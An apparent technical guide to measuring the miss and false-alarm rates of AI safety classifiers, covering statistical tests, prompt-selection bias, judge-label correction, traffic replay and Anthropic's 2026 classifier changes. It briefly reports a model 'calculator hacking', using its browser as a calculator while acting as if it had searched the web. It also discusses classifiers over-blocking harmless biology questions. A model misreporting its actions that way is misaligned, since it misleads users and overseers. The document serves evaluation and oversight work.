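Suppose a classifier misses none of 300 violating requests. If its true miss rate were m, the chance of this result would be (1 − m)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when m is about 1%. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%. A two-sided interval gives a slightly higher bound, 1.2% or 1.3% depending on the method. In general, if a classifier makes no errors on n requests, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n.

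To show that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%, an evaluator needs about 3,000 benign requests without a false alarm. A single false alarm among them raises the upper bound on the rate to 0.16%, and the evaluator then needs about 4,750 requests in total, with no second false alarm, to get it back to 0.1%.

Detecting a difference between two versions usually takes more data. The evaluator first chooses a significance level, usually 5%, which is the chance of declaring a difference when there is none. Power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. If each version gets its own sample, the number of requests per version is

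n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [m₁(1 − m₁) + m₂(1 − m₂)] / (m₂ − m₁)²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two error rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to 5% significance and 80% power.

| Change to detect | Requests per version |
|---|---|
| **Miss rate rises from 5% to 7%** | 2,200 |
| **Miss rate rises from 5% to 6%** | 8,200 |
| **False-positive rate rises from 1% to 2%** | 2,300 |
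| **False-positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2%** | 23,500 |

At a prevalence of 0.1%, finding 2,200 violations would mean searching about 2.2 million live requests.

### Testing both versions on the same requests

A paired comparison needs far fewer. Suppose both versions classify the same 1,000 violating requests:

| | New version catches | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version catches** | 910 | 40 | 950 |
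| **Old version misses** | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| **Total** | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The miss rate rose from 5% to 7%. McNemar's test, published in 1947, ignores the 940 requests on which the versions agree and looks only at the 60 flips. If the versions were equally good, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b newly missed requests and c newly caught ones,

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 20 / √60 = 2.58

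which gives a p-value of about 0.01. In other words, 60 coin tosses would split at least this unevenly about 1% of the time. If the evaluator wrongly treated the two miss rates as coming from separate samples, the p-value would be 0.06, and the result would no longer pass the usual 5% test.

Pairing helps because it cancels much of the variance between requests, and it helps more when fewer requests flip. Detecting a 2-point rise with 80% power takes about 1,200 violating requests if 6% of them flip and about 590 if 3% do.

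The formula for z is an approximation. The exact version of the test adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly. The mid-p version, a compromise, subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake compared the three versions in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (2013), using 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact version was too cautious, as it wrongly found a difference only 2.0% of the time on average when the target was 5%. The approximate version's error rate exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, though never by more than 0.4 percentage points. The mid-p version's error rate never exceeded 5%, and it had almost as much power as the approximate version, so Fagerland and colleagues recommend it.

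The choice between the approximate, exact and mid-p tests hardly matters with 60 flips, but it can decide the result for a small category. If 9 requests are newly missed and 2 are newly caught, the approximate p-value is 0.035, the exact one is 0.065 and the mid-p one is 0.039.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used a one-sided exact test to look for damage from quantization and other changes to how a model runs. They tested Llama-3.1 8B on about 25,000 questions from general benchmarks. One 8-bit version flipped 8.7% of answers between correct and incorrect but left accuracy the same (p = 0.60). Another, which used 8-bit numbers only for the attention calculation and its stored data, flipped 9.0% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points (p = 0.00002). An alarm based only on the flip rate would have treated the two versions alike. Rerunning the unchanged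 model flipped 1.3% of answers.

Kübler and colleagues also report detecting a drop of only 0.3 points in a 70-billion-parameter model. That evidence is weaker, because they ran three tests on each version and flagged a drop if any p-value was below 0.05. The smallest of the three was 0.025, which would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

Their results also show why one pooled test isn't enough. For a version of the 8B model with 8-bit weights, the pooled p-value was 0.21, but a test based on the largest drop on any one benchmark gave 0.014. An operator should likewise test violating and benign requests separately, along with any category where a decline would be serious.

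All these tests assume that the requests are independent. A test set with 200 requests, each translated into five languages, contains 1,000 items but less information than 1,000 unrelated requests. If results on two translations of the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large as the usual formula gives, the same as with 333 independent items. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by resampling whole questions together with all their paraphrases. It also cites Messing (2026), who found that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

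*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library that turns a table of per-item results into paired tests, confidence intervals and power calculations. In a reanalysis of nine models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, 3 of the 8 gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

### Limits on how much worse a new version may be

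"No significant difference" can mean that the test was too small. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 violating requests, and the new version misses 7 that the old version caught and catches 3 that the old version missed. The p-value is about 0.2, so the difference isn't significant. But the 95% confidence interval for the change in the miss rate runs from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 10.

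In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) consider an update that lowers a score by 20 points when the operator would tolerate a loss of 5, measured by a test with a standard error of 10 points. They calculate that a rule that blocks only updates with statistically significant harm would release this one 56% of the time. A noisier test would make release more likely, so the rule gives operators an incentive to collect less data.

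A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the new version is acceptable before release. The evaluator sets a limit ε on how much an error rate may rise, and the new version passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the rise lies below ε. In the example above, the harmful update would pass less than 0.1% of the time. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that choose between fixed options, describes the limit as the largest difference that does not matter in practice, and fixes it in advance. An evaluator who picks the limit after seeing the data can always find one that the new version meets. The audit uses a limit of 2 percentage points of accuracy but recommends a smaller one where a wrong action is much worse than a review.

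Each error rate needs its own limit, and the relative harm of each kind of error can help to set it. In a service with a million requests a day and a prevalence of 0.1%, a 1-point rise in the miss rate adds 10 misses a day, and a 0.1-point rise in the false-positive rate adds about 1,000 false alarms. If one miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, these two rises are equally harmful. A change that saves money, such as moving to a smaller model, might justify a looser limit. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends non-inferiority tests for such cases, where the new model has advantages that its error rates don't reflect.

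If the two versions are in fact equally good and a share F of requests flips, the number of requests needed for an 80% chance of passing is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × F / ε²

If 4% of violating requests change verdict between versions, checking that the miss rate has changed by no more than 1 point takes about 3,100 violating requests. If 0.4% of benign requests change verdict, checking that the false-positive rate has changed by no more than 0.1 points takes about 31,000 benign requests. When an edit changes a rule, these limits suit the control requests, whose labels should stay the same. The target requests, whose labels should change, need a separate test of whether enough of them received their new labels.

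Important categories need their own limits, since overall accuracy can hide a decline in one of them. Zhang and colleagues simulated an update that lost 2.2 points in one of 32 categories, slightly over the 2.0-point limit, with 512 examples per category. The rule that blocks only statistically significant harm released the update in 99.7% of trials, and the non-inferiority rule released it in 2.6%. Each release would have done little extra damage because the loss was so close to the limit, but the first rule would also let through larger losses when data are scarce.

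Because the new version has to pass in every category, the evaluator doesn't need a stricter significance level to account for the number of categories. But good versions often fail. If a version has an 80% chance of passing in each of ten categories, and the results are independent, it has only an 11% chance of passing in all of them. Zhang and colleagues saw this with small models that recognise handwritten digits. They had 35 to 37 test examples of each digit and a limit of 3 points, and every proposed update failed, including some with better average accuracy. Their procedure then keeps the old model.

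For a rare harm, there may never be enough data. If a test set has 50 requests about biological weapons and the new version misses none that the old version caught, the true rate of new misses could be as high as 6%. The operator can collect more examples, keep the old version, or accept a looser limit and have an expert read every flip in that category. The last option is sensible if there are few flips, but it won't find errors on kinds of request that the test set lacks.

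If the test allows each release to raise the miss rate by up to 1 point over the previous one, ten releases could all pass and still raise it by almost 10 points in total. To prevent this, the operator can also compare each new version with a fixed reference version.

### Choosing the best of many prompts

An evaluator who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the best score will usually overestimate how good it is. This effect is known as the winner's curse. Suppose 16 prompts all have a true miss rate of 10%, and the evaluator tests each on 200 violating requests. The standard error of each measured rate is 2.1 points. On average, the luckiest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution is 1.77 standard errors better than the mean, so the best prompt would seem to have a miss rate of

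10% − 1.77 × 2.1 = 6.3%

even though it is no better than the others. If all the prompts classify the same requests, part of the error is common to them and can't help one prompt to win. If half the variance is shared, the best prompt would appear to miss about 7.4%.

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* found that equivalent wordings sometimes produce real differences, so trying several is reasonable. However, *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that using the same scores both to choose a prompt and to report its accuracy biases the estimate, even though the model's weights never change and it has learned nothing from the test items.

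Automatic prompt optimisers make the problem worse, because they can try dozens of prompts on one small set. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better. The tasks were sorting questions by type, identifying what bank customers wanted and solving maths problems. When the models chose between rewrites using 16 items, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 separate items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

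The most relevant test for an operator with a working prompt started from an instruction that was already good. With 16 items, the loops' reported gains averaged 12.5 points on question types and 14.1 on bank messages. On the separate items, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first task and didn't change on the second. The reported gains for GEPA, a widely used prompt optimiser, were 25 points on both tasks when it started from its own best program, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. Few operators would choose a prompt with only 16 items in total, but many categories in a safety test set are about that small.

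Hu and Tang found that stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not improve the final prompts. Scoring the first and latest prompts on 64 held-out test items removed the average bias in the reported gains, although a typical estimate was still off by about 6 points. A test set that small can show that a reported gain of 15 points is not real, but measuring a real gain of 2 or 3 points takes at least several hundred items.

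The evaluator should choose the prompt and threshold on one set and freeze both before using the final set. If the new version fails and the operator edits it again, retesting it reuses the final set. If an operator tests 20 unacceptable versions, each with an independent 2.5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, searching 100 harmful updates for one that passed led to a harmful release 97.5% of the time. Dividing the significance level by the number of candidates cut this to 3.0%, but a stricter level also makes it harder for good versions to pass.

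An operator who plans to keep tuning prompts may care more about the reliability of the whole tuning process than that of one winning prompt. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) freeze a shortlist of prompts and repeatedly split a separate pool of items, using one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them. The resulting error bar includes the uncertainty from choosing among the prompts.

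### Correcting for imperfect labels

Reliable human labels are expensive, so evaluators often have a language model judge the requests instead. If the judge's own error rates are known, a formula published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978 can correct the result. Let p be the share of requests that the judge calls violations, q₁ its sensitivity (here another name for recall, unrelated to d′) and q₀ its specificity (the share of benign requests it recognises). The corrected share is

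θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For example, an evaluator might estimate a classifier's precision by asking a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity to check 2,000 flagged requests. If the judge calls 12% of the requests violations, the corrected precision is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85, or 8.2%. The raw figure is almost 50% higher because the judge also calls about 5% of the benign requests violations. With this judge, the raw figure is too high when the true precision is below 33% and too low when it is above that.

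The evaluator has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from requests that people have also labelled, which adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If people labelled 200 benign and 200 violating requests, the precision in the example has a standard error of 1.9 points, so the true value could plausibly be between about 4.5% and 12%. Nearly four-fifths of the variance comes from the 200 benign labels, and checking more flagged requests with the judge would barely help. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then putting most of the remaining effort into whichever kind of request contributes more uncertainty.

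The correction is almost useless for estimating how many violations the classifier misses in live traffic. In the service with a million requests a day, only about 0.01% of the requests that the classifier lets through are violations. The same judge would flag 5.01% of those requests, nearly all wrongly. Overestimating the judge's specificity by 0.1 percentage points would make the corrected share 0.13%, about 13 times the true value, and underestimating it by the same amount would make the corrected share negative.

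Such failures have happened in practice. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one specificity estimate was based on only three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged nothing in a batch where people had confirmed 23 defects, so the formula had no signal to correct.

A correction that works for one version may not suit another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' answers to biology questions. The judge's quality, measured as q₀ + q₁ − 1, was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. When Fiedler applied one model's correction to both, the better model appeared to be the worse one, and the confidence interval seemed to confirm this wrong result. The same could happen with a request classifier if the new version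 flags more borderline requests, where the judge makes more mistakes. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately for each model before sharing a correction.

Sometimes the judge isn't worth using. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's failure rate was below a set limit by combining a small human-labelled set with a large one labelled by a judge. This was more likely to confirm that a safe model met the limit than using the human labels alone, but only if the judge was accurate enough.

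An evaluator comparing two versions can often avoid the correction by having people label only the flips. If the versions classify the same 100,000 requests and disagree on 300, labels for those 300 are enough to count the misses and false alarms the edit added or removed. They aren't enough to calculate either version's miss rate, because the violations that both versions let through remain unlabelled.

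## Simulation and replay of traffic before release

Labelling only the flips works if the evaluator has a large set of realistic requests to run both versions on. A fixed test set is rarely large and realistic enough, and it can't show how many requests a classifier will flag in a day. Operators have four ways to estimate that before release. Replay runs the new version on recorded requests. A shadow run sends the new version live requests but doesn't act on its decisions. Operators can also test on synthetic requests, which a language model writes from the policy or while playing the part of a user. A numerical simulation predicts a day's errors from measured error rates and an assumed prevalence, without running any requests.

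| Method | Flag rate on real traffic | False alarms | Misses | Delays and failures under load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Replay** | Yes | After labelling flagged requests | After labelling passed requests | No |
| **Shadow run** | Yes | After labelling flagged requests | After labelling passed requests | Yes |
| **Synthetic requests** | No | On synthetic requests only | On synthetic requests only | No |
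| **Numerical simulation** | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted | No |

The flag rate is the share of all requests that the classifier flags. With prevalence π, miss rate m and false-positive rate f,

flag rate = π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f

A lower flag rate can therefore mean fewer false alarms or more misses. When Anthropic reported in August 2026 that retraining had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing, it gave no miss rate. A low flag rate still limits false alarms, since a classifier that flags 0.05% of requests can't wrongly flag more than 0.05% of them.

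### Flag rates on Anthropic's traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two classifiers that Anthropic trained to keep its models from giving out weapons information. One reads the request and the other reads the response. The first prototype resisted expert attackers well but refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for deployment. An improved version with the same policy refused about 1.74%.

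The 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals that Anthropic publicised came from a third version, whose narrower policy covered only chemical weapons. The researchers measured it on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, with a margin of error of nearly 0.2 percentage points either way.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, gave the successor system a much larger test, running it in shadow on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. A first stage that uses little compute reads the model's internal activations during each exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The first stage escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges were flagged.

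Anthropic's public summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries" and an 87% drop from the original system. Both descriptions go further than the paper. Cunningham and colleagues counted flags on all queries and reported no labels, so some flags may have been correct. The 87% figure also comes from comparing systems with different policies on different traffic. In the paper's table, the previous generation refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the drop is about a third. Two intermediate designs refused less, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but they needed more compute, and attackers found serious weaknesses in them at a higher rate per attempt.

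The same table shows that a public dataset can roughly predict refusal rates on real traffic but miss differences between systems. The researchers set the thresholds of the previous-generation system and one intermediate design so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%, about half as much.

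The shadow run did not produce a miss rate. Anthropic instead paid people to attack the system, which indicates how much effort a determined attacker needs to get past it but not what share of ordinary violations it misses.

### Faults that appear only on live traffic

A shadow run can also expose mistakes that nobody thought to test for. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a checker that looks for fabricated content in an AI agent's output. On the first day in shadow mode, the checker's rule against repeated boilerplate flagged star ratings, which about ten of the agent's sources legitimately repeat. This false alarm would have recurred every day in enforcement. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the checker then raised no alarms for 26 days.

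Even after those 26 days without a false alarm, the 3/n rule implies that false alarms could still occur on up to about 11% of days. A checker that never fires might also be missing every failure. The evidence against that is an offline test in which this checker caught all six failures, but a checker that misses 39% of failures would do that well 5% of the time.

Shadow mode is also useful for simpler controls. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway whose operators test new usage limits in shadow mode, because a limit also counts usage from before it was switched on and can block people immediately if it is enforced from the start.

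A shadow run of a request classifier doubles the number of calls, and the operator can't repeat it under the same live conditions. But it measures how often the new version times out or returns unreadable answers on a busy server.

### OpenAI's replayed conversations

The largest published replay tested chat models rather than classifiers. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had the unreleased model write the next reply, and used another model to grade the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they graded real traffic the same way and compared the rates.

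Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts chosen because they had caused problems before, did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, though, the replay forecasts were no better on average than assuming no change from the previous model, because many rates barely moved and the previous month's figure was already a close forecast for those.

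The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. The regenerated replies should have matched the recorded ones in their overall rates, but the largest discrepancies remained. Differences between the replay software and the live system therefore contributed more to the error than changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

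Operators of request classifiers can apply this check by replaying the current version on its own recorded traffic and comparing the replayed verdicts with the recorded ones. If more verdicts differ than in ordinary repeated runs, the replay probably uses a different template, a shortened conversation or a different parser, and its results for the new version are suspect. Replay should otherwise be easier for a request classifier than for a chat model, because the request is already complete and there are no tools to simulate.

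Recent traffic is probably the best material for replay, because misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although OpenAI also changed system prompts during those periods. Even a replay of 1 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million.

### Missing users and missing reactions

Privacy rules limit which requests an operator can replay. In its study, OpenAI removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allow their data to improve its models. It also excluded business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. A classifier could therefore raise many false alarms on corporate documents that such a replay would not reveal.

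Some customers don't allow their requests to be stored. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Anthropic dropped a 30-day retention requirement less than three months after introducing it, following complaints from businesses. Anthropic still runs its real-time classifiers on zero-retention customers' traffic. A shadow run could also count flags on that traffic, but reviewers would have no stored requests to label.

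Outside researchers usually can't access private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges, so they have to use public ones. Williams and colleagues used WildChat, which dates from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private traffic.

Neither replay nor a shadow run can show how users will react to the new version. Someone whose harmless question gets blocked may reword it or give up, and an attacker will try something else. An operator can observe these reactions only by enforcing the new version's decisions, ideally on a small share of traffic first. Recorded traffic also reflects the old classifier's decisions. If the old classifier blocked a conversation at the second message, the records contain no third message for the new version to classify.

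### Which requests to label

Suppose a classifier has a miss rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 0.2%, and the operator replays a million requests, 1,000 of which are violations. The classifier flags 2,948 requests, including 950 of the violations, and passes 997,052, including the other 50. Before labelling, the operator knows only how many requests the classifier flagged and how many it passed.

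The flagged requests are easy to assess. A random sample of 400 would contain about 129 violations, giving an estimated precision of 32%, give or take 4.6 points. The operator can then estimate that the classifier caught about 950 violations and raised about 2,000 false alarms, each give or take about 135.

Misses are much harder to count, because only one passed request in 20,000 is a violation. A random sample of 10,000 passed requests would contain half a violation on average. To estimate the number of misses to within 20%, reviewers would have to find about 96 of them, which means labelling about 1.9 million passed requests.

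Skipping this step can be badly misleading. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) tested a keyword filter on 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of which were toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate, and 58% of the comments it removed were toxic, but it found only 33% of the toxic comments.

Wei and colleagues recommend stratified sampling. A second classifier scores the passed items, the evaluator divides them into groups by score, and people label a random sample from each group. The estimate is then

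misses = sum over groups of (violations found × requests in group / requests labelled)

In their simulation, where 4.1% of the passed comments were toxic, this saved up to half of the labelling. The example below applies it to the 50 misses, with 10,000 labels in total.

| Score from second classifier | Passed requests | Actual misses | Requests labelled | Each miss found counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
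| **High** | 10,000 | 35 | 2,000 | 5 |
| **Middle** | 90,000 | 10 | 3,000 | 30 |
| **Low** | 897,052 | 5 | 5,000 | 179 |

The standard error is about 36 misses, half that of a simple random sample of the same size but still too large for an estimate of 50. Most of this error comes from the low group. In 97% of samples, reviewers would find no violation there, and the estimate would average 45. In the other 3%, finding a single violation would add 179 to the estimate. Labelling therefore measures the near misses fairly well, but it measures poorly the violations that both classifiers score as harmless. A second classifier of a different kind helps because it is less likely to miss the same violations as the first.

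Pinterest samples in a similar way every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, in which an item's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score. To keep the estimate unbiased, the system divides each selected item's contribution by its probability of selection. In three policy areas, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample 6- to 11-fold.

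The researchers also simulated how strongly to weight the sample by the score. Weighting by the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Weighting by its fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself, because violations with low scores then rarely enter the sample and count very heavily in the estimate when they do. A worse risk model widened the interval by up to 63% but did not bias the estimate.

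Using a language model lets Pinterest label between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day in each of these areas. Using one to count a classifier's misses would be risky, because violations are so rare among passed requests that nearly all the misses it reported would be false. People would have to check every reported miss, and they still wouldn't find the ones the model overlooked.

### Requests written by a language model

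Synthetic requests can test a rule before anybody has broken it, and they require no private data. Sharma and colleagues generated requests from a written policy, then paraphrased and translated them or disguised them with known attack techniques. Kang and colleagues used a similar method to generate requests for Poly-Guard.

The researchers used this method mainly for training. A classifier trained on one model's requests may recognise that model's style, so they held back 5,681 attack attempts for testing that used techniques absent from the training data. The guarded system refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. These attempts are a better test than new requests generated in the same way as the training data, but they all pursued the same ten questions about chemical weapons.

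Language models can also play users in longer conversations, and several 2026 studies compared them with real people. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) gave 24 simulators the goals of real WildChat users. They grouped all the conversations by how the user behaved and measured how differently real and simulated users were distributed across the groups, with 0 meaning no difference. On coding tasks, two sets of real users differed by 0.03, while the best simulator differed from real users by 0.25. The gap was larger on writing tasks. Most simulators resembled one another, so adding more may bring little variety, but combining two that behaved differently narrowed the gap.

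In customer-service tests, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated users were too wordy and polite and gave all the relevant information at the start. AI agents succeeded with 63.6% of human customers but with up to 77.8% of simulated ones. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the model that played the user changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. It also found that simulated users represented speakers of African American and Indian English least well.

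None of these studies tested a request classifier, but they help explain why classifiers look more accurate on synthetic requests than on real ones. Short, vague or angry requests are probably the easiest to misread, and simulated users seldom write them. The accuracy gap is likely widest for people whose English differs from the simulator's.

### Simulating a million requests

Before any replay, an operator may have only test results and a rough idea of prevalence. Suppose a classifier missed 15 of 300 violating requests and wrongly flagged 20 of 10,000 benign ones, and the operator believes that between 0.05% and 0.2% of traffic violates the policy. Multiplying the middle values gives 50 misses and about 2,000 false alarms per million requests. A simulation shows how far off those figures could be. Each round has five steps:

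1. Draw a miss rate from the Beta(15.5, 285.5) distribution. This describes which rates are plausible after 15 misses and 285 catches, and about 95% of draws fall between 3.0% and 7.9%. The extra half in each number is a standard convention, which Williams and colleagues also use, and it stops a test without errors from implying a rate of zero.
2. Draw a false-positive rate from Beta(20.5, 9,980.5). About 95% of draws fall between 0.13% and 0.30%.
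3. Draw a prevalence between 0.05% and 0.2%, with values below and above 0.1% equally likely (a uniform draw on a logarithmic scale).
4. Draw the number of violations among a million requests at that prevalence.
5. Draw the number of violations that the classifier misses and the number of benign requests that it flags.

Over many rounds, the results settle at roughly these values:

| | Median | Range of the middle 95% |
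|---|---|---|
| **Misses** | 50 | 18 to 120 |
| **False alarms** | 2,010 | 1,260 to 3,020 |
| **Precision** | 32% | 17% to 53% |

To find out which input causes the spread, the operator can fix one at its central value and run the simulation again.

| Input held fixed | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 18 to 120 | 1,260 to 3,020 |
| **Prevalence, at 0.1%** | 27 to 83 | 1,260 to 3,020 |
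| **Miss rate, at 5%** | 22 to 101 | 1,260 to 3,020 |
| **False-positive rate, at 0.2%** | 18 to 120 | 1,910 to 2,090 |

Prevalence accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in misses, the miss rate for about a quarter, and chance for the rest. Even a perfect measurement of the miss rate would leave a range of 22 to 101 misses, so spending the whole budget on more violating test requests would leave much of the uncertainty in place. The number of false alarms depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate, because raising prevalence from 0.05% to 0.2% removes only 1,500 benign requests from the million, and therefore only about three false alarms.

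Replay can supply the two most important inputs. In the earlier example, labeling 400 flagged requests gave an estimate of about 1,860 to 2,130 false alarms. It also showed that the classifier had caught about 950 violations, which together with a 5% miss rate implies a prevalence near 0.1%. This narrows the range for misses to about 26 to 84. The miss rate is now the main uncertainty, so a larger test becomes worthwhile. If the classifier missed 60 of 1,200 violating requests in that test, the range for misses would narrow to about 32 to 72.

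The spread reflects the operator's uncertainty about the false-positive rate more than day-to-day variation. If the true rate is 0.3%, it will be 0.3% every day, and a week of traffic will produce about 21,000 false alarms instead of the expected 14,000.

The ranges are also too narrow if the test requests differ from live ones, because the simulation treats both as samples from the same population. An Anthropic classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations but 0.038% of real traffic, so the test estimate was 2.6 times too high because the requests differed. The simulated range for false alarms allows for a factor of only about 1.6 in either direction.

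## Classifier changes in deployed products

Once a classifier is in use, customers notice its false alarms, and its operator can measure changes on real traffic. Anthropic changed the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 models several times in 2026. When these classifiers flag a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older Opus model usually answers instead, which the company calls a fallback. In announcing the changes, Anthropic wrote more about the requests the classifiers flagged than about those they missed.

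| Date | What Anthropic changed | Effect on flags | Evidence on misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **June 9** | Launched Fable 5 with broad new classifiers | Flags in under 5% of sessions | Flagged 407 of 410 runs of a hacking benchmark |
| **June 30** | Retrained the cybersecurity classifier | More flags on routine coding, no figure | Blocked one reported technique in over 99% of cases |
| **August 7** | Rewrote the biology rules, made new training data and retrained | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks in tests | A statement that it still "generally" flags risky requests |
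| **September 1** | Released Fable 5.1 with a narrower cybersecurity policy and updated classifiers | About 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives | Top score on a set of harmful examples |

### The safety margin

A classifier's safety margin is the set of requests it is designed to flag even though they are probably benign. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a request has to look clearly safe to get through, and that Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In biology and chemistry, the company went further and sent most requests to Opus 4.8.

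A developer can create a margin by lowering the threshold. With the bell curves used earlier, lowering it from 0 to −2 cuts the miss rate from 6.7% to 0.6% but raises the false-positive rate from 2.3% to 16%. A developer can also train the classifier to flag harmless requests on a risky subject. Either way, the margin gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier may reach only the harmless material inside the margin.

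Anthropic gives two reasons for launching with such broad blocking. First, its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help that they couldn't find elsewhere, and such a person can disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research. Second, waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months, even for people who never ask about biology. In terms of the cost formula, Anthropic considered a miss so much worse than a false alarm that it justified a very low threshold. The argument is stronger for a fallback than for a refusal, since the user still gets an answer from a capable model. But Anthropic also had a commercial interest in launching early, and the users who got the weaker answers bore most of the burden.

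### Complaints after the launch

A day after the launch, *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) reported that customers were getting refusals to harmless questions. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had sent his routine incident-response and forensics tasks to Opus 4.8. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

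The unsigned *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested Fable 5 on the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| **High-school biology** | 15 |
| **Virology** | 11 |
| **College chemistry** | 9 |
| **College medicine** | 8 |
| **Computer security** | 0 |
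| **Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics** | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The sample is small, but a classifier that flagged only 80% of school biology questions would have had a 3.5% chance of flagging 15 in a row. The document's conclusion that the classifier flagged school biology more often than virology is less certain, because an exact test of 15 against 11 gives a p-value of 0.10. The overall rate of 36% is a poor guide to ordinary use, because half the questions came from the four subjects with blocks.

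Whether these blocks were errors depends on the policy. Anthropic had chosen to send most biology requests to another model, and a question about natural selection is a biology request. The classifier was largely doing what its developers intended, so the rules had to change, and training it to follow the same rules more accurately would have helped little.

Lee's case is different. In early July, Anthropic published its cybersecurity policy, which sorts requests into four tiers:

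- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as penetration testing, which they should block until Anthropic can verify who is asking.
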